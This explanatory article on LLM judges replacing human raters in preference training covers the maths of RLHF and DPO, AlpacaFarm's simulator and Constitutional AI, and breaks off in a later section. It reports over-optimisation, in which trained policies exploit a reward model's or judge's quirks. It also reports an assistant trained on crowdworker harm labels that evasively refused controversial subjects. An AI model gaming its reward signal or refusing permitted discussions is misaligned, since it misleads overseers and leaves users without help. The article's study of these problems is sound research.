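# LLM judges as stand-ins for human raters in preference training, and whether their biases pass into the models they train

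## How preference labels train a model, and where an LLM replaces the human

Preference training is a late stage in turning a large language model (LLM) into a chatbot or other assistant. An LLM writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By this stage the model can already answer questions, and preference training changes which answers it tends to give. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label recording which answer is better. In the standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid people supply the labels. Developers now often use another LLM instead, called an LLM judge, which they prompt or train to compare or score answers. When its labels and scores replace human ones in training, they are called AI feedback. An LLM judge that researchers set up to reproduce human raters' choices, sometimes including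 their inconsistency, is called a simulated annotator.

Developers replace human raters with LLM judges mostly to save money and time. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). An LLM judge needs only a prompt and some computing time, and it can run overnight. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that simulated labels cost about a fiftieth as much as crowdworkers' labels. Researchers disagree about whether the simulated labels match human judgement closely enough, and whether they also pass the judge's own biases to the models trained on them.

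### From two answers to a change in the model

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The developer takes a model that has already learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and samples two answers from it, which differ because sampling involves chance. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer, has a neat bulleted list and contains a mistake about how air scatters light. A rater, human or LLM, picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label make one preference pair, which doesn't record why the rater preferred A or by how much.

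Training needs some link between labels of this kind and quality, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical score r, its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers has no effect. Under the model, the choice is also partly random, so with a lead of one point, about 27 labels in 100 go to the lower-scoring answer. The model also puts all answers on a single scale of quality. If half the raters strongly prefer brevity and the other half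 strongly prefer detail, the fitted scores will be nearly equal.

The next step is to change the model in training, the policy, so that it writes higher-scoring answers. Developers do not simply maximise the score. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for the standard objective, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

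where x is a prompt and y an answer that the policy writes to it. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference would rarely write. The number β sets the price of moving away.

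Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty. The scores are reliable only for answers similar to those the raters compared, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues include the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the training score keeps rising while quality by the intended standard falls.

In theory, this objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If A scores one point above B, this policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A modest but consistent difference in scores can therefore make the model almost certain to produce one kind of answer over another, so the source of the scores matters a good deal.

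### What the training methods do with the signal

*PPO with a reward model.* Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which Ouyang and colleagues run after fitting a reward model, a language model whose last layer is changed to output one number instead of text. Fitting it means minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In the PPO stage, the policy writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the divergence penalty token by token. It then compares the result with the prediction of another network, called the critic or value function. The answer's tokens become more probable if the result is better than predicted and less probable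 if it is worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive for very large steps. The label on the sky pair therefore reaches the policy through the reward model, which extends it to answers no rater has seen. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

*Direct preference optimisation (DPO).* Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. They turned the exact solution round to express the reward through the policy itself: r equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities,

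−log σ( β · log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β · log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

for a pair in which A won. A training step on the sky pair pushes the probability of A up and that of B down, and pushes harder the more the policy's implied scores have the two in the wrong order. The method draws no new answers during training, so the rater's whole influence lies in a fixed file of labels. It does lean heavily on Bradley–Terry. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, note that where preferences are nearly unanimous, DPO may overfit the labels and in effect ignore the penalty. The reason lies in the formula, since σ reaches 1 only when the gap between scores is infinite.

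*Best-of-n sampling* leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The model writes n answers to the prompt, a reward model or judge scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. This adds computation every time the model is used, instead of during training. Dubois and colleagues use 1,024 answers per prompt by default. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, a variant known as expert iteration, in which case the scorer's choices do affect the weights.

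*GRPO with a judge's scores.* Group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a variant of PPO without the critic. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives a score, and the group's average serves as the baseline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines an answer's advantage as its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, subject to a clipping rule and a divergence penalty as before. An LLM judge can supply the scores directly, for instance by marking each answer out of ten against a written rubric, so no preference pairs are needed.

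If a judge scores four answers 6, 7, 7 and 8, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Adding one mark to every score doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean removes it. But scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 produce the same advantages as the wider spread, so when answers are otherwise equal, a slight bias in the judge can move the policy as much as a large difference in quality would.

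These methods differ in how long the rater stays involved. In DPO, the rater can finish before training starts. In GRPO with an LLM judge, the judge scores new answers at every training step, which people could hardly do fast enough. The InstructGPT pipeline also used a model to score answers during training, but that model was trained on the human contractors' labels.

### The jobs an LLM can hold

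In a single project, "replacing the human" can therefore mean having an LLM write the answers that raters compare, label the pairs, score new answers during training, or grade the finished model. The table compares the InstructGPT project with the simulated version of AlpacaFarm, a research framework in which LLMs stand in for human raters.

| Job | Ouyang and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues |
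|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | Mostly GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Labelling the pairs | Contractors | Simulated annotators |
| Scoring during PPO | Reward model fitted to the contractors' labels | Reward model fitted to the simulated labels |
| Marking the final model | Mainly contractors | Simulated annotators |

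Evaluating a model usually means computing its win rate, the share of prompts on which a rater prefers its answer to that of a fixed rival. This closely resembles labelling, and Dubois and colleagues use nearly the same procedure for both. If the same judge does both, its biases can shape the model and then raise the model's score. A final check by humans, or at least by an unrelated judge, is needed to distinguish real improvement from a close match to the first judge's biases.

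A different problem arises when the judge also wrote some of the answers. The model that writes the answers need not be the policy. Developers often reuse public sets of preference pairs whose answers came from another model, so a judge may compare its own text, or a closely related model's, with an unrelated model's. Two projects that both report using AI feedback may therefore have little in common, and evidence about an LLM in one role does not necessarily apply to another.

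### Noise and bias

Judges also make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Suppose the human majority has a clear favourite in each of 1,000 pairs of answers, and the favourite is the longer answer in 500 pairs and the shorter one in the other 500. A judge that errs at random gets a quarter of all the pairs wrong. A judge biased towards length gets every pair right when the longer answer is better, but half of them wrong when the shorter one is. Both make 250 errors, so both agree with the human majority on 75% of pairs (their agreement rate).

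Their labels are nonetheless very different training data. The random judge's errors favour longer and shorter answers equally, so the longer answer wins 500 times out of 1,000, as it does with the human majority. Under the length judge, it wins 750 times. Errors that favour no particular kind of answer are called label noise, while errors that consistently favour answers with some feature, here length, are called systematic bias.

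Noise yields to repetition. If eleven random judges with independent errors vote on each pair, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Eleven copies of the length judge will go on leaning towards long answers however often they vote. The same holds inside the Bradley–Terry model. Flipping a quarter of all labels at random turns a 90% preference for A into a 70% one; the gap shrinks, and training needs more pairs to find it, but A stays ahead. A bias towards length adds a term to the score, so that the labels follow

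σ( r(A) − r(B) + b · [length of A − length of B] )

and a reward model fitted to them learns r plus a bonus for length. More labels from the same judge only measure the bonus b more precisely.

Xia and colleagues define bias more broadly, as any gap between the judge's probability of preferring an answer and the human probability. By that definition the random judge is also biased, since it turns a 90% probability into 70%. The narrower sense is more useful for studying what a trained model learns, because only errors in a consistent direction push the policy towards a feature people did not ask for.

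Human labels are themselves an imperfect standard. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. People also tire, misread and disagree, and they too may be swayed by length or a confident tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has more noise but less bias than synthetic data. By that rule, a developer who replaces human raters with an LLM gets more consistent labels, but their consistency is not evidence that they are right.

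## The case for simulated annotators as a research tool: AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm as a simulator, a cheap way to compare training methods before paying for human labels. They deliberately added random errors to their LLM judges' labels because they found that labels cleaner than human ones gave misleading comparisons. By contrast, a developer who trains a chatbot on an LLM's labels normally wants them to be as consistent as possible. The paper first appeared in May 2023, and its models and prices date from that year. Its evidence is still useful because the team also ran the main methods on human labels, so the simulator's results can be checked against results from human labels.

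### The purpose of the simulator

In early 2023, researchers outside the large companies had little evidence to help them choose a preference-training method. OpenAI had recently disclosed that only one of its instruct models, text-davinci-003 (Davinci003 for short), had used PPO, and some people had begun to question how much reinforcement learning mattered. Comparing methods with human raters was expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to label 10,000 preference pairs, and another $242 for each model they evaluated. Trying six methods at five settings each would cost over $7,000 in evaluation alone, and each round would take days.

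AlpacaFarm splits the work into two stages. A researcher first trains models with all the candidate methods on simulated labels and uses simulated judges to compare the results. The researcher then uses the best method to train a new model on human labels, and users see only that model. In a talk in October 2023, Dubois and colleagues called the simulator a "gym environment", a term from reinforcement learning for an artificial setting where a program can practise.

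Ranking training methods is an easier job for a simulator than replacing human raters outright. The simulator can get many individual labels wrong, and the models trained on them can be mediocre, as long as it puts the methods in the same order as human data would. An error that affects every method equally, such as underrating them all by eight points, doesn't change the order. Errors that favour one method over another can change it, for example if one method produces much longer answers than its rivals and the simulated judges overvalue length.

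The team therefore tested the simulator on whole training methods. They used each method to train a model on simulated labels, which simulated judges evaluated, and another on human labels, which people evaluated. They would consider AlpacaFarm successful if the two procedures ranked the methods similarly.

### Building it

The prompts came from the Alpaca dataset, a collection of 52,000 instructions with example answers. Dubois and colleagues set 10,000 aside for future use and divided the other 42,000 into four parts:

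- 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, which turned LLaMA 7B (a model with seven billion parameters) into the starting model for every method
- 10,000 instructions for preference pairs, with the starting model writing two answers to each
- 20,000 instructions without labels, for methods such as PPO that need fresh prompts
- 2,000 for development and tuning

To label the pairs, the team created 13 simulated annotators, each combining an OpenAI model with a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. The prompts differed in the number of worked examples, the number of pairs labelled at once and the format of the verdict. One of the GPT-4 prompts instructed the model to prefer long answers, and another instructed it to prefer short ones. All 13 annotators ran at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes the output partly random, so the same annotator could label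 the same pair differently on a second run.

Some of the design worked around problems with the simulated annotators. They often preferred whichever answer came first, so the software put the two answers in random order. ChatGPT sometimes replied that neither answer was better, even though its instructions told it to pick one. The researchers made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less probable in its output and asked for a short explanation followed by a yes-or-no verdict in a fixed format.

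For training, AlpacaFarm then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The software did this by replacing half the labels with coin tosses, which are wrong half the time, so the team only had to buy the other half.

The same 13 annotators evaluated the finished models, without the random flips. The flips would have made the gaps between models smaller and harder to measure, but would not have changed the models' expected order.

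Each model answered 805 test instructions, and the annotators compared its answers with Davinci003's. The instructions came from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Most of the published examples are everyday requests, such as help with handwriting or ideas for children's toys. To check whether the mix resembled real use, AlpacaFarm compared it with 200 instructions that people had typed into a public Alpaca demo. The systems' simulated win rates on the two sets correlated closely (r² = 0.97), which supports the choice of instructions. Because simulated annotators judged both sets, the correlation doesn't show whether they are good substitutes for human judges.

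The simulator came with working code for six training methods. PPO, best-of-n sampling, expert iteration and Quark use a reward model. Quark repeatedly trains the policy on its own highest-scoring answers. The other two methods learn directly from the preference pairs. Binary FeedME fine-tunes the model on the preferred answers, while binary reward conditioning labels every training answer as good or bad and later asks the model for a good one.

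### What it cost

The 2023 conference version of the paper gives three ratios of human to simulated cost. Dubois and colleagues estimate that a whole experiment cost $3,150 with human feedback and $70 with AlpacaFarm, a factor of 45. A thousand training labels cost $300 from humans and $6 from the simulation, a factor of 50. A thousand evaluation labels cost the same $300 from humans and $12 from the simulation, a factor of 25. Simulated training labels were half the price of simulated evaluation labels because half of them were assigned at random, so this noise accounts for the whole difference between the factors of 25 and 50.

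The October 2023 talk compares $14 per thousand simulated labels with $2,000 per thousand human labels, a factor of about 140. The paper puts the human price at about $300 per thousand, which is the better figure to use because it agrees with the other sums. For example, $242 for 805 evaluations works out to the same rate.

### Agreement, and the human raters behind it

The team recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to provide the human labels. Thirty-four people took a test of 25 comparisons on which most of the paper's five student authors had agreed. The team hired the 16 who matched the authors' answers more than 70% of the time and paid them a median of $21 an hour.

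The pool of simulated annotators, without flips, agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs. A crowdworker whose vote wasn't counted in the majority agreed with it on 66%. This is a low bar, because always choosing the longer answer scores 62.2% on the project's human labels, according to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the documentation for the same group's later evaluation tool. The designers didn't treat agreement as decisive. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, better than the pool and the average crowdworker, but they decided against using it alone because it was too consistent.

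Dubois and colleagues also measured what they called bias by comparing the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human labels for each pair. The majorities disagreed on 38% of pairs for the evaluation pool and 33% for one of the best GPT-4 prompts, so repeated voting did not bring the judges much closer to the human view. Some of this gap is noise in the human labels, because people often disagree and a different group of four can easily produce a different majority. For this reason, the measure probably overstates the true bias, according to the documentation for the later tool.

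The team complicated the comparison by checking each crowdworker's choices against GPT-4's during labelling. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, no better than chance and clearly less often than the others, so the researchers stopped working with this person and removed their labels.

The excluded worker may well have been clicking at random. But AlpacaFarm used GPT-4 to help decide which workers' labels to keep, and those labels were meant to test a simulator built partly on GPT-4. The effect on the headline figures is probably small. If one of 16 workers did an equal share of the labelling and agreed with the majority half the time, keeping that person would lower the average human agreement by about one point. It would also make the majority noisier and so lower the judges' agreement with it. Comparing each worker with the other crowdworkers would have been a cleaner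 way to find a careless one.

### Did it rank the methods correctly?

The main test compares win rates from the two procedures. For methods that use preference labels, the two columns below give results for different models, one trained on simulated labels and the other on human labels. For the remaining systems, only the evaluation differs.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
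|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-n | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised only, all 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised only, 10,000 examples (the starting model) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001, an older OpenAI model | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 |

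The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. They differ in two places. Human raters put PPO above ChatGPT and the model trained on 10,000 supervised examples above the one trained on 52,000, but the simulator ranked both pairs the other way.

Dubois and colleagues don't consider either mismatch a major mistake, because they would not expect a 7B model to be much better than ChatGPT, or more supervised data to do much harm. They may be right, but this means trusting the simulator over the human raters who were supposed to be the standard. They do have an independent explanation for the ChatGPT mismatch. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer ones. On the group's later evaluation tool, ChatGPT without the limit won 89% of comparisons with Davinci003, while the PPO model won 44%.

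The ChatGPT mismatch also shows how a simulator can give misleading results. The simulated annotators rated GPT-4 and ChatGPT about nine points higher than people did, and the starting LLaMA model about eight points lower. Both groups judged the same systems, so the difference comes from the judges, and the researchers noticed a preference for text from the judge's own model. An offset between model families matters little when every method starts from the same LLaMA model, but it can easily reverse a comparison between a LLaMA model and ChatGPT.

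The correlation of 0.98 is also partly due to easy cases, since almost any sensible judge would put GPT-4 at the top of this list and an untuned LLaMA at the bottom. Without the four models that the team did not train, the correlation is 0.94. The two rankings of the remaining six models differ by a single swap between neighbours, and one more such swap would lower the correlation to 0.89. With so few models, the correlation can't distinguish a very good simulator from a fairly good one.

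For a researcher choosing a preference-training method, the order of the methods matters more than either coefficient. PPO came first in both columns, followed by best-of-n, expert iteration and binary FeedME. This agreement is the best evidence for AlpacaFarm, because the simulator was built to compare methods. Some of the gaps are small, though. PPO led best-of-n by 1.8 points in simulation, and each win rate had a standard error of 1.7 or 1.8, so a different sample of instructions might have put best-of-n first.

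Two of the six methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, are missing from the human column. Both had done worse than the starting model during development, so the team didn't pay for a human evaluation of them. The comparison therefore could not show whether either method fails only in simulation. Such an error would be serious for someone using the simulator, because nobody will try a good method with human labels after it fails in simulation.

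### Why a more consistent judge was a worse simulator

Dubois and colleagues first tried the simplest design, a single GPT-4 prompt with no added noise, and found that it did not reproduce an important feature of human data.

They measured how consistent each source of labels was by checking how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. A perfectly consistent annotator would score 0 and a coin toss 0.5. They called the result variance:

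| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13, no flips (evaluation) | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, 25% flips (training) | 0.43 |

The crowdworkers' variance of 0.35 matches, within rounding, their 34% disagreement rate. The researchers describe both pools as close to human variance, although the training pool's variance is slightly nearer to a coin toss's than to the crowdworkers'.

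AlpacaFarm then ran PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration with three sources of labels: people, the noisy pool and the single GPT-4 prompt. Each source also judged the models built from its labels. The team gradually increased the number of PPO steps or candidate answers to choose from, and tracked the win rate as the reward model's score rose.

Training on human labels led to over-optimisation, with the win rate rising at first and then falling. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps of a run that could last 390. The noisy pool of simulated annotators reproduced the rise and fall, but with the single GPT-4 prompt the win rate kept rising. A researcher relying on that simulator would have concluded that more optimisation is always better. They would also have picked the wrong method, because choosing the best of 1,024 answers came out far ahead of PPO in that simulator, while PPO was ahead on human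 data.

The reward model explains this, because all three methods optimise its scores. Those scores contain mistakes, since the model was fitted to only 10,000 labels. It makes few mistakes about GPT-4's preferences, which are consistent and therefore easy to predict. But GPT-4 also judges the results, so any quirk in its preferences counts as quality, and training can keep pushing the policy towards that quirk without lowering the win rate.

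The flips in the noisy pool halve the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one, so it takes about four times as many labels to estimate that difference equally well. This means 10,000 labels from the noisy pool give at most as much information about the judges' preferences as about 2,500 clean ones. A reward model fitted to the noisy labels has more errors, and optimisation tends to exploit them.

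Small errors scattered evenly over all answers would only slow progress. The win rate falls only if some bad answers receive very high scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that one answer in 200 is bad but gets the top score by mistake. Best-of-n would pick such an answer about 2% of the time when choosing among 4 candidates, 8% among 16, 47% among 128, and more than 99% among 1,024. The benefit of more good candidates grows more slowly, so beyond some point extra candidates make the result worse.

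A further experiment separated the effect of the random flips from that of using different judges. The team trained reward models on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and from the pool of 13 annotators, each with and without the flips, and then used the models for best-of-n sampling. Without flips, the win rate kept rising for both the single prompt and the pool. Adding flips produced most of the over-optimisation, and the variety among the 13 annotators contributed much less.

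The result is strong evidence that label noise can cause over-optimisation, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause in human data. Dubois and colleagues tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation, rather than deriving it from how often their crowdworkers contradicted themselves. Because they chose the noise level to produce over-optimisation, its appearance does not independently validate the simulator.

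Human errors are also unlikely to follow the same pattern as AlpacaFarm's random flips, which affect close and obvious pairs equally often. People presumably make more mistakes on close pairs, and the crowdworkers marked about 18% of their choices as only slight preferences. AlpacaFarm claims only that variability is part of the reason for over-optimisation with human labels.

### Using the simulator's models directly

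AlpacaFarm's users are supposed to retrain the winning method on human labels. AlpacaFarm also tested what happens if they skip that step. Crowdworkers compared PPO models trained on different kinds of labels, again with Davinci003 as the baseline.

| Model | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55 |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
| Starting model, before preference training | 44 |
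| PPO on labels from the noisy pool | 43 |

GPT-4's labels improved the model by six points, roughly half the eleven-point gain from human labels. The noisy pool's labels produced no measurable improvement, since 43% and 44% are indistinguishable with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Yet the simulated judges scored the resulting PPO model at 46.8% and the starting model at 36.7%, a gain of ten points. Anyone who relied on the simulated evaluation would have released the PPO model, even though people liked it no better than the starting model.

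Dubois and colleagues conclude that faithfulness trades off against performance. The noisy pool behaves more like human raters and is better for comparing methods. The single GPT-4 prompt is less faithful but trains a better model, so they recommend a consistent annotator for anyone who plans to use the trained model directly.

The practical advice fits the results, but the trade-off may be less general than it sounds. The evidence for it comes from two simulators that differ in more than noise, since the pool includes ChatGPT and Davinci003 while the single prompt uses only GPT-4. Human labels don't fit the trade-off, because they are perfectly faithful by definition and also trained the best model.

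Human labels were also far noisier than GPT-4's, with a variance of 0.35 against 0.10. If noise were all that mattered, GPT-4's labels should have produced the better model. GPT-4 may consistently reward things that people don't value, or overlook things they do. Another possible explanation is that the crowdworkers who judged the final models came from the same group as those who had labelled the training pairs, which would favour the model trained on that group's preferences. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but either way the remaining five points come from a systematic difference between GPT-4's preferences and the crowdworkers', which reducing the noise in GPT-4's labels would not remove.

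A higher win rate didn't necessarily mean a more accurate model, even when the model was trained on human labels. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model answered in one sentence that the German people had. The model trained on human labels gave a full paragraph of history that wrongly named Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor. The model trained on the noisy pool gave an even longer answer, which began with two invented tribes arriving around 2300 BC. AlpacaFarm says it is unclear whether preference training improved the models' knowledge or truthfulness.

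### The limits of the test

Dubois and colleagues trained only models that started from LLaMA 7B and tested them on fairly simple, single-turn instructions. The human evidence came from 13 crowdworkers, who may not represent people in general. More consistent raters might need a less noisy simulator. Bavaresco (2025) later found that the reliability of LLM judges varied widely with the property they assessed and the expertise of the human raters they were compared with, so a simulator validated on Alpaca's instructions would need to be checked again before being used for medical advice, for example.

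The simulator was also more reliable for choosing a method than for choosing its settings. For PPO, the team used a divergence penalty (the β described earlier) of 0.02 on human labels and 0.002 on simulated ones, so copying the simulated setting into the human run would have made the penalty ten times too weak. They attribute such differences to the scale of the reward model's scores. Random flips shrink the differences between scores, so a penalty of the same size holds the policy back more.

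The assumption most likely to fail elsewhere is that the judge is much stronger than the model being trained. In 2023, GPT-4 was far more capable than a 7B LLaMA, and Dubois and colleagues call it an "oracle" in this sense. They acknowledge that such a judge isn't always available in practice. A company training the most capable model, for example, has no stronger model to use as a judge. Dubois and colleagues leave the case where the judge is also the model being trained to future research.

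## The case for training directly on AI labels

AlpacaFarm presents simulated labels only as a way to test training methods before using human labels. Earlier work had argued that models could be trained directly on AI labels. Supporters of this approach wanted to lower costs, but they had also seen human raters reward the wrong things, and they thought an LLM could apply written principles consistently to far more answers than people could read.

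### Written principles instead of harm labels

When Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers for harmlessness, they rewarded evasive ones. The assistant trained on their labels often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with an LLM's but kept the human labels for helpfulness.

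The LLM worked from 16 short principles, which the team called a constitution. Under one of them, the better response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the first stage of training, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle, and the team fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. In the second stage, that new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model chose between them, again using a random principle. This gave 182,831 AI-labelled pairs. The team added 135,296 human-labelled pairs about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the combined data and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

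The AI labels were probabilities instead of plain verdicts. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of its choices, and the models trained on its labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the models' responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.4 between two scores, while a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6, so the limit kept the judge's confidence from creating large gaps in reward. On average, it has the same effect as flipping 40% of a fully certain judge's labels. The team had to suppress most of the judge's decisiveness, which supporters count as an advantage of AI judges.

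Crowdworkers then chatted with the finished models and chose between their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI harm labels less harmful than those trained on human harm labels. The models trained on AI labels were also almost never evasive. The comparison was not quite even, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas the human harm labels had been collected earlier, under instructions that did not cover evasiveness. Models trained on new human labels, collected under the later instructions, might have done as well.

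The experiment better supports a claim about speed. The team could change what counted as a good refusal by rewriting a few sentences instead of buying tens of thousands of new labels. They did so when over-trained models became preachy and began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". New principles that discouraged overreaction seemed to help, although the team judged this only by reading samples.

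They also argued that a constitution makes training more transparent. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, but nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and say what they add up to. This advantage is real but limited, because how the judge applies a phrase like "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" depends mostly on its own interpretation of those words, which isn't in the constitution. The team also admitted that they had chosen the principles ad hoc for research, and thought a wider group should rewrite them.

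### A direct comparison with human labels

Anthropic's reward model learned from both human and AI labels, so its results could not show how AI labels would do alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Their three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. For each task, they took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, label them again. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model.

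The judge saw each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and the team averaged its probabilities. If it gave one answer a probability of 0.8 in the first order and 0.6 in the second, the label was 0.7. Human evaluators then ranked the trained models' answers without knowing how the models had been trained. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named model won. The corrected figures estimate what that share would have been if both answers had been equally long.

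| Comparison | Summaries (%) | Summaries, corrected (%) | Helpful replies (%) | Helpful replies, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Human labels against starting model | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| AI labels against human labels | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant before the correction. On the harmlessness task, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-labelled model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled model and 64% for the starting model.

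This result is more favourable to AI labels than AlpacaFarm's, where models trained on human labels did better, perhaps because the same group of crowdworkers both labelled the training data and judged the models. Lee and colleagues used human labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, so their models trained on human labels didn't have this advantage. The tie therefore doesn't show that AI labels would match new human labels collected with the final evaluation in mind.

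The comparison has other limits. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement after the team corrected for length. An LLM judge also helped choose which saved version of each model people would evaluate, so even the models trained on human feedback were selected partly by AI. Still, the main finding rests on human evaluation, with three raters for each item, and it is the strongest early evidence that AI labels can replace human ones on ordinary tasks. The team estimated that AI labels cost about six cents a pair, less than a tenth of the price of human labels. But they recommended trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment, because a judge's biases could pass into the model and become stronger.

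### More labels and a finer scale

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) argued for AI labels on the grounds of scale. Open-source developers had few preference datasets, and those were small or limited to a few tasks. The team collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 preference pairs, almost three times as many as in Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data.

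To make its scores more consistent, GPT-4 received a written description of each mark, saw all four answers together and had to explain its scores. The pool included large and small versions of the same models so that each writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. Otherwise, a reward model might learn to recognise style instead of quality.

Detailed instructions can't remove every inconsistency. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023)

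 reports one that affects people and LLMs alike: when raters scored two answers separately and also compared them directly, the two verdicts disagreed in 60% of cases. The finding in *Peering Through Preferences* matters here because UltraFeedback's pairs come from scores, and direct comparisons might have produced quite different labels.

Cui and colleagues used the data to train UltraLM, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, with PPO. Its average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reward model had also learned from three human-labelled datasets, so the gain can't be credited to AI labels alone. In a check on 266 pairs, people gave the trained model an average win rate of 64.3% and GPT-4 gave it 67.3%. They disagreed more on individual benchmarks. People preferred the model more often than GPT-4 did on one (68.1% against 57.1%) and less often on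 another (46.3% against 61.0%). The human check covered only the trained model, so the gain of almost 17 points is based on GPT-4's judgments alone.

### The objection from stronger labellers

By early 2024, many open-source developers were fine-tuning a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then improving it with preference labels from GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the second step helped mainly because GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5. If so, developers could get the same benefit by having GPT-4 write the answers used for fine-tuning.

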